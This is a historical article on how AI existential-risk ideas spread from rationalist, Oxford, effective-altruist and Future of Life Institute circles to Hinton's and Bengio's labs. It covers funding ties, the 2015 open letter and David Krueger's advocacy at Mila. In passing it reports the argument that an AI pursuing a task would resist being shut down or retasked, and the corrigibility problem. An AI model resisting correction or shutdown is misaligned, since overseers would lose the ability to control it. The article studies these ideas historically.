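# How AI safety ideas reached the Toronto and Montreal deep-learning labs

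## Who are the people and groups in this story?

Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal did as much as anyone to create deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. In 2023 both began warning publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. A loose collection of writers, philosophers, institutes and donors, most of them outside university computer science, had been arguing this for about two decades. Few AI researchers took them seriously at first. Some of Hinton's and Bengio's students and colleagues knew people in this group or had read their work. People disagree about how much these connections influenced the 2023 warnings.

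### The two labs

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on data. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight. The standard training method, backpropagation, compares the network's output with the desired output, then works backwards from the last layer to the first, changing the weights to shrink the difference. Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams rediscovered the method and showed what it could do in 1986. Hinton moved to Toronto a year later, when most AI researchers thought little of neural networks.

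A neural network called AlexNet changed their minds in 2012. Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's graduate students, believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train one on ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford had assembled. Krizhevsky trained it on a computer with two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent about a year adjusting and retraining it until it beat its competitors. Hinton, the principal investigator, told Hsu that the idea had been Sutskever's, and added, "Alex made it work, and I got the Nobel Prize." After AlexNet, the share of leading computer vision papers that used neural networks went from almost none to almost all.

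The three men had formed a company, DNNresearch, which Google bought in March 2013. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton split his time between Google and his university research, as the university described in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). Sutskever left in 2015 to help found OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. Hinton stayed at Google half-time for ten years, according to his University of Toronto biography, and left in 2023 over the risks of unrestrained AI development, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Geoffrey Hinton*. So during the decade that matters most here, he had colleagues at both Google and the university, and an idea could have reached him through either group.

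The Toronto lab is now much larger than Hinton's own group. It includes the machine-learning faculty who succeeded that group at the university and at the Vector Institute, an independent research institute that opened in 2017 with Hinton as chief scientific adviser. The University of Toronto's *Toronto's Vector Institute officially launched* lists the institute's funding as $50 million from Ontario, $40 million to $50 million from the federal government, and more than $80 million over ten years from more than 30 companies.

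When Bengio began graduate school in 1985, nobody at his university worked on neural networks, he told the podcast ACM ByteCast (2024). He found the few people who did by reading papers and going to conferences, where he met Yann LeCun, later a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton in Toronto, and eventually Hinton himself. In 1993 he founded his own lab in Montreal. Two pieces of his work led directly to current chatbots. In 2000 he presented a neural network that modelled language by giving each word a learned list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings got similar lists. In 2014 his group added attention, a way for a network to pick out the parts of its input that matter for the next step. The transformer, the design behind large language models, stacks many layers of attention.

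The Montreal lab became Mila, originally short for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. It partnered with McGill University in 2017, became a nonprofit in 2018 and moved into new premises in 2019. Its community now includes more than 1,400 people, and in 2022–23 it trained 905 students, interns and research assistants. A community that large could include a few people who worry about human extinction, and we couldn't infer the director's opinions from theirs.

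The Toronto and Montreal labs were in close contact, so they were not isolated groups that each heard about AI risk separately. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to back a programme on neural computation, which Hinton then led for ten years. The programme opened a summer school in 2005 with 28 participants, and by 2024 the school had more than 2,700 alumni, according to Sandusky (2024) in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, which Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*, traces to that programme.

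### What the safety community worried about

"Safety community" is a convenient name for the researchers, writers, institutes and funders who worked on existential risk from AI before it was a mainstream concern. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. By this definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if machines permanently took over every important decision, even if nobody died.

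The worry centres on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained the difficulty in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). A designer gives the system a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the system looks for whatever scores highest. If the rule leaves out something people care about, a weak system may do little harm, but a very capable one will find outcomes that score well and are terrible. Russell's small-scale example was a household robot that cooks the cat because the fridge is empty and the children are hungry.

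Russell proposed that machines learn what people value, since nobody can write all of it down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a score and tries to raise it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what a person does and works out what score the person seems to be raising. A robot that sees its owner grind coffee beans every morning should conclude that she values coffee. Russell acknowledged that people disagree about values, and that he did not know whether a system that behaved well at one level of ability would still do so as it became more able.

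### The parts of the safety community, around 2012 to 2015

Outsiders often treat the safety community as a single movement. In those years it had several parts, with different origins and habits.

The rationalist circles formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI. His research organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Yudkowsky spent the next few years arguing on a mailing list and grew exasperated with how people reasoned. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he decided he would have to teach people to think before he could recruit AI safety researchers. From late 2006 he did so on Overcoming Bias, a group blog with the economist Robin Hanson, and in February 2009 his posts became the starting material for a new forum, LessWrong.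 Activity there peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 page views a day. Then many of the core members left for other projects, and prominent writers moved to their own blogs, the best known of which became Scott Alexander's. Most of this material was free, and a student in Toronto or Montreal could absorb much of it without meeting a rationalist, so this kind of influence is hard to trace.

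The Oxford philosophers worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Sandberg (2024) tells its history as an insider in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and admits to some bias. In its first years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became the main subject more or less by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that presented the case for AI risk to a general audience. The institute's members were academics who published in journals and held conferences. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the then-new AI company DeepMind, spoke at one of their events in 2011. When AI researchers doubted that AI safety was real science, members of the institute began to attend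 and publish at AI conferences.

Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most good per unit of effort or money, also took shape in Oxford, through the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. It began with global poverty. Ord had shown that some health programmes do many orders of magnitude more good per dollar than others, so a donor who does not compare them can easily lose 99% of the benefit. To someone who applies the same comparison to human extinction and counts the people who would otherwise live in the future, a small reduction in risk can look like the best use of money. Many effective altruists accepted this argument and gave AI risk priority, though many others kept working on poverty or animal welfare. The movement matters to this history largely because of Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in it, which made AI risk a priority in March 2015 and has since been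 renamed Coefficient Giving.

The Future of Life Institute was the organiser in this story, working mainly through open letters, conferences and grants. Its five founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists the others as Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. The institute's *Our history* dates its launch at MIT to May 2014. Within eight months, the founders had brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico for a conference on the technology's future.

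Russell came from none of these groups. He is a professor at Berkeley and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the field's standard textbook. Its first edition, which he dates to 1994, already had a section asking what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. That was six years before Yudkowsky's institute existed and fifteen before LessWrong, so the worry had at least one origin inside computer science. But Russell also drew on other people's arguments. He told Quanta Magazine that "the community" had refined its arguments over the previous few years, without saying which community he meant, and he illustrated the most convincing of them with an example from Bostrom's book, a machine that turns the planet into a junkyard of paperclips.

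### Where the groups overlapped

People moved easily between these groups. Sandberg counts Overcoming Bias, the blog that made Yudkowsky well known, among the Oxford institute's outreach projects. Yudkowsky also spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Ord worked at the institute while helping to start effective altruism. Tegmark wrote a paper with Bostrom in 2005 on the odds of a doomsday catastrophe, nine years before he co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Russell gave the keynote at a conference that Bostrom's institute hosted in Oxford in September 2013.

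The groups first drew on shared funding in 2015. After the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, about $6 million of it for a first round of grants. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 and described the round in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won funding. The recipients included Russell, several people at Oxford and a researcher at MIRI. According to Sandberg, researchers at Bostrom's Oxford institute received $1.8 million, roughly a quarter of the total. Between 2005 and 2016, the institute got 60% of its funding from a school within its university, 20% from a reinsurance company and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy later became its most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

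Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal and professional ties among the people involved. Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, helped run the grant round, and he was a friend and former colleague of one of the people deciding on Open Philanthropy's contribution. MIRI's previous director had joined the funder's research staff, and its current director shared a house with two other members of that staff. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped review the applications. Dewey later joined Open Philanthropy as its programme officer for AI risk.

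A critic can fairly call this a small world, but grants also went to established computer scientists with no evident ties to it, such as Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon and Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State. Open Philanthropy said that funding mainstream academics was part of the purpose. It also noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winning projects, possibly because some strong applicants had withdrawn. In 2015, then, the safety community had money, a bestseller and a famous ally in Russell, but only a small presence in deep learning, the field in which Hinton and Bengio worked.

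### The question

By 2024 Hinton, Bengio and Russell were publishing together. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", in the journal *Science*, has all three among its 25 authors, according to Hinton's University of Toronto list of papers. People disagree about how the two Canadians came to share these concerns. Supporters of the warnings often present them as scientists who looked at their own technology and drew their own conclusions. For instance, the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* introduces Hinton as a man who is suddenly sounding the alarm after a lifetime in the field, and mentions nobody who influenced him. Critics reply that the ideas came from a small ideological network. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of powerful AI itself to a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL, which includes rationalism and effective altruism. The journalist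 Cade Metz has been writing a book about an internet ideology behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a summary in a letter that Zack Davis, a long-time rationalist, wrote to him in August 2025. That thesis concerns companies, and it would need separate evidence to cover Toronto and Montreal. The question is whether contact with the safety community undercuts the claim that the Canadian warnings arose independently of rationalist circles. "Independently" could refer to where Hinton or Bengio first met the idea, why he came to accept it, or who paid for the work, and the answer may differ for each. A person can also know an argument for years without believing it.

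### Main events, 2012 to 2026

- **2012:** Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton publish the AlexNet result.
- **March 2013:** Google buys DNNresearch.
- **May 2014:** The Future of Life Institute holds its launch at MIT.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **January 2015:** AI researchers and safety advocates meet in Puerto Rico.
- **December 2015:** Sutskever, Musk and others found OpenAI.
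- **January 2017:** The Future of Life Institute holds a second conference, at Asilomar in California.
- **2017:** The Vector Institute opens in Toronto.
- **March 2019:** Bengio, Hinton and LeCun win the Turing Award.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute calls for a pause in training the largest AI systems.
- **May 2023:** Hinton announces his departure from Google and speaks publicly about the danger.
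- **April 2024:** The Future of Humanity Institute closes.
- **October 2024:** Hinton wins the Nobel Prize in Physics, jointly with John Hopfield.
- **June 2025:** Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI designs.
- **February 2026:** A panel under Bengio's chairmanship publishes the second International AI Safety Report.

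## What did Hinton and Bengio say about dangerous AI before 2023?

Hinton and Bengio both talked publicly about the dangers of AI for years before 2023, usually to say that they worried more about governments, armies and advertisers than about machines taking over. Anyone who claims that a student or a conference changed their minds has to start from those earlier views. Interviews from the time are the best guide, since people who have changed their minds can misremember what they used to think.

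### The open letter of January 2015

Hinton and Bengio both signed the Future of Life Institute's first open letter on AI. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, dates the letter to 11 January 2015, a week after the Puerto Rico conference ended. In the list of signatories under the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), their names are next to each other, just below Yann LeCun's. Sutskever, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also signed. When AI Magazine printed *Research Priorities* that winter, its editor reproduced the earliest signatures in order, and Hinton's and Bengio's were twelfth and thirteenth out of nearly 7,000. They had signed by 12 May, when the blogger Korbonits (2015) noticed their names on the list in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise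 of the Machines"*.

By the spring of 2015 both men had signed a letter organised by the safety community. Their signatures show contact with that community but very little about what either man believed, because almost anyone in AI could have agreed with the text. The letter said that AI was progressing steadily, that it might help to end disease and poverty, and that researchers should work on making it robust and beneficial as well as more capable. Its strongest demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and its darkest phrase was "potential pitfalls". It does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it gives no dates. A separate document listed research topics ranging from economics and law to computer security, and included a section on superintelligence.

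Signing the letter is weak evidence that someone feared AI, because sceptics signed it too. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and dismissed fears of AI as a "Frankenstein complex", signed it, as did Yudkowsky. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, explained in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that he wanted it to calm the press and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and that a few people could study it.

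Selman wasn't speaking for everyone involved. Just after the article appeared, Musk announced his $10 million for the institute's grants and talked about scenarios in which civilisation never recovers. The magazine then added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Organisers and signatories could want different things from the same letter, so Hinton's and Bengio's own words are much better evidence of their views than their signatures.

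### Hinton's conversation with Bostrom

In The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (21 May 2015), Hinton predicted that computers would have something like common sense within a decade and that people might grow quite attached to the programs they chatted with. Even so, he played down the warnings of Musk, who had called AI humanity's greatest existential threat. Hinton said he was "more scared about the things that have already happened", meaning the mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden had exposed. He was more worried that improving the technology would help the agency misuse it than he was about autonomous killer robots.

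He was due to speak at the Royal Society in London the next day. This was almost certainly the meeting where the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian watched him talk to Bostrom, a scene he describes near the end of The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Bostrom had given a talk earlier in the day, and an audience member had objected that nobody would be able to contain AI. Bostrom replied that he was a little frustrated that people who thought controlling AI was probably hopeless and people who thought the problem was easy enough to be solved automatically both concluded that there was no need to make any effort now.

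Hinton seems to have had this reply in mind when he talked with Bostrom as the conference wound down. He said he did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and that "I am in the camp that is hopeless." Given what he had just told the Guardian about common sense, he must have meant AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Bostrom asked whether he thought it would not be a cause for good, and Hinton answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

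Khatchadourian heard an echo of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. At other times Hinton quoted Oppenheimer directly. When asked about working on dangerous technology, he used to say, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, which draws on his 2023 interview with The New York Times. By 2023 he had stopped saying this. The line is a rather odd defence because it doesn't deny the danger. In Oppenheimer's full remark, people argue about what to do with an invention only after it works, which is reasonable only if there is still time to argue.

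Khatchadourian also asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton said this was like asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological wiring, but otherwise less intelligent things did not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones.

That last answer is very close to what Hinton told audiences after he left Google eight years later, so he already accepted a central premise of the case for existential risk. He may have got it from Bostrom's book or from the press coverage of Musk, or he may have thought of it himself, since it isn't a difficult idea. It doesn't seem to have troubled him much, most likely because he would have been 122 by 2070. His forecast was also later than those of many of his colleagues. In a poll that Bostrom had recently run, the median AI researcher gave human-level AI an even chance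 of arriving by 2050. A few sentences at a drinks reception are only limited evidence of what he believed, but Hinton said similar things at greater length three years later.

### Hinton from 2018 to 2022

By 2018 Hinton was giving a wider and slightly earlier forecast. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Ford (2018) asked him when a machine might hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person. Hinton thought there was a reasonable chance of this in 10 to 100 years, but only a very small chance before the end of the next decade. He also thought there was a big chance that something else would wipe out humanity within the century. He considered two threats much bigger than AI, a global nuclear war and a disgruntled graduate student making a virus that is very contagious, very lethal and slow to show symptoms. He said people should worry about those,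 "not ultra-intelligent systems".

He wanted countries to treat weapons that kill without human involvement as they treat chemical weapons, and he worried about AI being used to manipulate voters. On jobs, he thought any harm would come from how societies shared the gains, not from the technology. He favoured "lots of regulation" but said he was no expert on it.

In the 2018 interview, Hinton told Ford that very advanced intelligence would need communities of AI systems, because many systems exchanging what they had learned could take in far more data than one. He presented this as an engineering requirement, but in 2023 the speed at which digital systems share knowledge became one of his main reasons for alarm. He also told Ford that he expected neural networks to stay bad at reasoning for quite a long time, and that he did not expect a single general-purpose machine. In December 2018, the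 headline of VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis* (2018) attributed to both men the view that human-level general AI was "nowhere close to being a reality".

Hinton's later recollections of the years up to 2022 agree with this. He told Toronto Life, for *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), that he had believed for about fifty years, and as recently as the year before, that the brain would stay superior to AI for the foreseeable future. In the New York Times interview, he said he had thought smarter-than-human AI was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". He told Ben Lazarus of The Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". That seems about right, since he had thought about the threat long enough to give Khatchadourian an argument and then went on with his work.

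### Bengio's 2016 interview

Bengio was more dismissive than Hinton, at least in public. According to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), he said in 2012 that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, but added "ask me again in 10 years". His fullest early statement is *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), an interview with MIT Technology Review dated 29 January 2016. The magazine introduced him as someone who could put the warnings of Musk and Stephen Hawking in perspective.

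Bengio's first reason for calm was that AI advances slowly. He said each impressive demonstration came after many years of small steps, some as mundane as using more data and computing power, and nobody was going to find a magic recipe in a garage. His second reason was that nobody built AI that could make itself smarter and then use its new ability to improve itself again, until people lost control of it. He said a learning system improves very slowly and in very specialised ways, by working through millions of examples, and does not rewrite its own program.

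He also thought that the science was missing something big. People had to label huge numbers of images before a machine could learn from them, and children don't learn to see that way. He thought machines didn't understand language either. To show that it understood, a machine would have to read a paragraph and answer any question about it as a person would, and "we are still far from that". He gave no date for human-level AI, but his test was fairly specific, and less than seven years later ChatGPT came close enough to passing it to make him reconsider.

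Knight then asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences. "Absolutely," Bengio said. "We ought to be talking about these things." For the foreseeable future, though, he worried more about misuse: bad military applications, advertising clever enough to manipulate people, and the loss of many jobs.

LessWrong readers disagreed about how to interpret the interview. V_V (2016), who posted it there in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, counted Bengio among the public sceptics of imminent extinction. One commenter replied that Bengio had dealt thoroughly with "imminent" but had passed over the more distant danger. This seems fair, because the fact that today's systems learn slowly is a good reason to expect a delay but doesn't help anyone control a more capable system later. David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Bengio's lab, was more encouraged.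 He wrote that he had spoken with Bengio about the subject several times and that Bengio had "moved on this issue" since the previous year.

### Bengio on weapons, bias and power

Bengio showed little sign of having changed his mind by 2018. When Ford asked him that year about Musk's and Hawking's warnings, he said he was not concerned. He thought it was fine for some people to study the question, and that things might be different in a few decades, but for now it was "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He went further than in 2016 by suggesting that such fears might be distracting from problems that governments and companies could act on immediately.

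Bengio had signed a letter to KAIST, a South Korean university that seemed to be heading towards research on autonomous weapons. He told Ford that the university had since promised to avoid military systems without a human in the loop. He opposed letting machines decide who goes to prison, because they have no understanding of right and wrong. He was also concerned that biased data could reinforce discrimination, and that AI would give more power to those who already had a lot of it. Targeted advertising helps large companies to hold off smaller ones, and a government could use face recognition to build "a Big Brother society in just a few years". He didn't trust companies to regulate themselves. That November, he told MIT Technology Review that he didn't completely trust armies either, which in his view tend to put duty before morality. Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern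 AI, is Worried* reproduces the exchange.

The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence reflects the same priorities. The Université de Montréal launched it in November 2017 and published the final version in December 2018, after consulting experts and members of the public. Its ten principles include well-being, privacy, equity, democratic participation and prudence, and one clause reserves the decision to kill for human beings. None is about extinction. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio includes the declaration in his earlier work, along with his efforts on bias and a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, from 2020 to 2022. He clearly took the social effects of AI seriously for years before he took extinction seriously, so indifference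 to ethics can't explain the delay.

### How far each man had to move

In *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Lovely's interview from the autumn of 2023, Bengio says that he first came across the idea of existential risk from AI about a decade earlier and didn't pay much attention. He thought human-level AI was 20 to 100 years away and that the benefits would arrive long before the danger. If anyone had asked him then about machines smarter than people, he says, he might have answered, "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want."

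By that account, Bengio belonged to the second of the groups that had frustrated Bostrom at the Royal Society, those who expected the control problem to be easy. Hinton had placed himself among those who thought control was hopeless. Both carried on with their research because they thought the danger was at least decades away.

Hinton and Bengio both knew the basic argument by 2015, so no one could have introduced them to it after that. First hearing it had not persuaded them. Hinton already doubted that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and expecting such AI much sooner might have been enough to alarm him. Bengio had to change his estimate of when it would arrive and also become less confident that builders could simply make their machines obey. Some of his students at Mila disagreed that it would be so simple, and Krueger had been telling him so since at least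 2016.

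## What did safety-minded students do at Mila?

David Krueger already worried about human extinction when he joined Bengio's lab as a master's student in 2013. He is the clearest link between the safety community and Mila in those years, partly because he has written so much about it. His fullest account is a series of posts, *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), and he has told a shorter version to the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons. In both he was looking back over about ten years, but a few things that he and others wrote at the time are still online and mostly support him.

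### How Krueger got to Montreal

When Krueger started at Reed College in Oregon in 2007, he thought of AI as science fiction. He immediately met a fellow student who was a fan of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts that people will merge with their machines. The student convinced Krueger that creating AI would be the most important event in human history. Krueger took every related course he could find, concluded that nobody in the field knew how to build a machine as intelligent as a person, and guessed that such a machine was at least a century away.

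He came across the case for existential risk separately, in what he calls "obscure corners of the internet". He doesn't say which ones, but he probably means rationalist circles, since he later posted on LessWrong and in 2015 sent his labmates a link to its wiki. He told Mattila, in an interview in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that the people making the case were basically outside the field of AI and that he found them pretty compelling.

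He did not accept all of it, so the argument he brought to Montreal was partly his own. He was never quite convinced that a superintelligent system would necessarily want to take over the world, but he thought people might build one that did, through recklessness or because competition rewarded it. For instance, a company might design a system to pursue profit above everything else because its rivals would otherwise win. He told Mattila that he still thinks the source of the problem is more social than technical.

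Hinton's teaching made AI safety urgent for Krueger. He had first heard of deep learning in the summer of 2009, during a research placement in Houston, when a professor gave a five-minute talk on neural networks and ended by saying that they didn't work. In late 2012, while trying to choose a subject for graduate school, he watched Hinton's free online course. He learned about AlexNet's victory and saw a network produce text one character at a time. The text rambled, but it contained plausible new words that the network had made up. His estimate for human-level AI dropped from a century or more to a couple of decades, and by the end of the afternoon he knew that he had to join a deep-learning group. He drew a more alarming conclusion from the course than Hinton, who was still saying in 2015 that AI would not arrive before 2070.

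Krueger chose Montreal because he thought it was the best place in the world for deep learning. Hinton had just left for Google, and LeCun was about to leave for Facebook. Krueger expected that the experts had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it. He told the Commons committee that he had hoped for good reasons, but "nobody was really thinking about it." He did meet a few researchers who welcomed being replaced. For most of his time in the field, he said, extinction was taboo, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

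As far as he knows, Owain Evans, who later supervised him on an internship, was the only person before him to go into AI largely because of the risk of extinction. He may have missed several people, but there can't have been many. Bengio told Lovely in 2023 that he estimated about 0.1% of machine-learning researchers used to pay attention to the question.

### The email debate of 2015

Krueger kept quiet at first while he learned to program. He first remembers the subject coming up over drinks, when a labmate asked the table what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said that it would "eat the earth" and that anything after that was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that such a system would probably have grand ambitions, would aim to spread quickly through the reachable universe, and could turn the planet and its people into something more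 useful to it. Safety researchers call aims like these instrumental subgoals, meaning aims that are useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources or staying switched on. His labmates don't seem to have met the idea before, and they were surprised that he had an opinion at all.

The argument began in earnest after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and newspapers printed simplified versions of it. Krueger recalls Bengio saying that the worries in the press came from people who "read too much science fiction". This is easy to believe, because Bengio used almost the same words to Ford in 2018. Bengio then went on Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster, to play down the fears. He posted the programme to his group's mailing list with an article that, as Krueger remembers it, criticised the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

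The article was almost certainly the Popular Science piece in which Selman said he wanted the letter to calm people. Krueger's reply mentions the note the magazine added after Musk announced his $10 million, so the exchange took place no earlier than mid-January 2015. If this was the article, Krueger's description of it is slightly off, because it criticized the frightened coverage of the letter more than the letter itself. Bengio was among the first to sign, and he may well have shared the article because he agreed with Selman's reading of the letter.

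Krueger reprints his reply in full. He wrote that he agreed more with the alarmists than with the article, though not entirely. He thought the research priorities attached to the letter didn't sound urgent enough, probably because the organisers wanted wide support. To him, the document seemed to show that people understood almost nothing about the topics that mattered, so he wanted researchers to switch to them in large numbers. He considered political change an even bigger priority. Companies and governments would gain from powerful AI immediately, and he expected that to outweigh distant risks for many of them. He admitted he didn't know what to do about this and suggested, with a smiley, starting with world peace.

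He also pointed his labmates to passages in the document that the article had left out. One says that a system pursuing a task has a natural reason to avoid anything that would stop it, so it would resist people who wanted to switch it off or give it another job. Another is about "corrigible" systems, which would let people correct them or shut them down. Krueger quoted the abstract of the paper cited there, which ends by calling this simple problem "wide-open". Yudkowsky and two colleagues at MIRI had written that paper with Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute. His other source was a LessWrong wiki page that collected interviews with AI researchers about the risks. He recommended it for its range of expert opinion and listed the names he recognised, including Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg.

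By early 2015, Yudkowsky's institute and forum had both appeared on Bengio's mailing list. Some of this material came through the Future of Life Institute, in a document attached to a letter Bengio signed. Krueger was unusual mainly because he had read the material closely.

Krueger counts 66 replies in the thread, 21 of them his own and 11 from Bengio. Other people in the group wrote more than half, which suggests that the subject interested the lab even if few members agreed with Krueger. Eleven messages is also a lot for the head of a large group to write on a topic he considered science fiction. Krueger does not reproduce any of them, so it is hard to tell whether Bengio was testing the arguments or just dismissing them.

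People in the lab also argued in person, over several weeks or months. Krueger most vividly remembers Bengio saying that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. This is a fair reply to the view that size alone produces intelligence, though Krueger doesn't mention what Bengio was replying to. But it gives no reason to think that a large, well-designed network with plenty of data would stop at the human level. It has also aged badly, since by August 2023 Bengio thought it likely that GPT-4 owed its progress over ChatGPT to more computing power, longer training and better data, with no fundamental change in design.

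Krueger cites the whale argument to show how weak the objections were, but he was on the other side of the debate, so his example may not be representative. He also got wrong when Stuart Russell began speaking publicly about these concerns. His first post put it around the time of Bostrom's book, probably within a year after it, but in his second he corrected himself, saying that Russell had raised them at a conference panel in 2013. The earlier date makes it stranger that Russell had so little effect in Montreal. By Krueger's account, people around him dismissed Russell as "good old-fashioned AI", a disparaging name for the hand-programmed methods that came before machine learning. Russell's famous textbook apparently didn't count for much in the lab, because its members thought their own work had made the book obsolete.

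### What people wrote at the time

In the memoir, Krueger says Bengio softened "pretty quickly", going from something like "this is nonsense" to accepting that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably think about it, though more pressing problems came first. Bengio's January 2016 interview with MIT Technology Review fits this later view well.

LessWrong users discussed that interview in V_V's thread. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who posted as "Vika", objected to grouping Bengio with Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher who had compared fears of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In her view, Ng saw no point in predicting so far ahead, whereas Bengio and LeCun thought advanced AI was far from imminent but approved of people working on its long-term safety. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, posting as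 "jsteinhardt", agreed and added that it was unproductive to think of these researchers as on anyone's side.

Krueger, then a doctoral student, joined in later that year. He compared the interview with a Popular Science article from a year earlier about AI researchers' disagreement with Bill Gates, and called the difference significant progress. He said that LeCun and Ng had changed their views too, not only Bengio. He was optimistic that attitudes in machine learning would keep improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough.

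This comment is better evidence than the memoir. Krueger wrote it within two years of the email debate, under an account others could connect to him, while he was still working in the lab. But it describes only a small shift in views. Around 2022 another user asked him whether leading researchers had shifted any further. He answered that progress had continued at about the rate he would have expected, or maybe a bit faster, and that GPT-3 had helped somewhat. He didn't report that Bengio had changed his mind.

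The second thread, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, dates from 2017, after Open Philanthropy announced its support for technical work there in *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017). One commenter called Bengio's leadership of the project "a pretty large change of mind for him". This commenter had found Bengio dismissive when they spoke at a conference three years earlier, and thought that the Future of Life Institute's conference that year had changed his mind. Someone else had heard a rumour that Krueger was one of the main people pushing safety at Mila. Another commenter confirmed it, saying that Krueger ran AI safety meetups there and had "played a significant role in getting Yoshua Bengio more interested in safety."

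Neither commenter was clearly in a position to know what had influenced Bengio. The first had one conversation, in about 2014, then heard about the grant and inferred the cause from what had happened in between. But by Krueger's account, Bengio had already softened by 2016, before that conference. The commenter who credited Krueger at least knew about the meetups, which suggests some contact with the lab or with Krueger, but didn't explain how they knew the cause. Both explanations could be true, since a student could have made Bengio more willing to attend a conference, which could then have made him more willing to lead a project.

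Both commenters also seem to have overestimated the change. Bengio's interview with Ford a year later shows that he still wasn't worried himself. He was happy for other people to study the question, which is enough to explain why he would accept money for it.

A commenter in the thread wrote that Krueger was working with 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives careers advice, to help people get into AI safety, and that he had organised a related online group. By 2017, then, he was helping the safety community to recruit while he studied at Mila.

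### From Mila to the extinction statement and back

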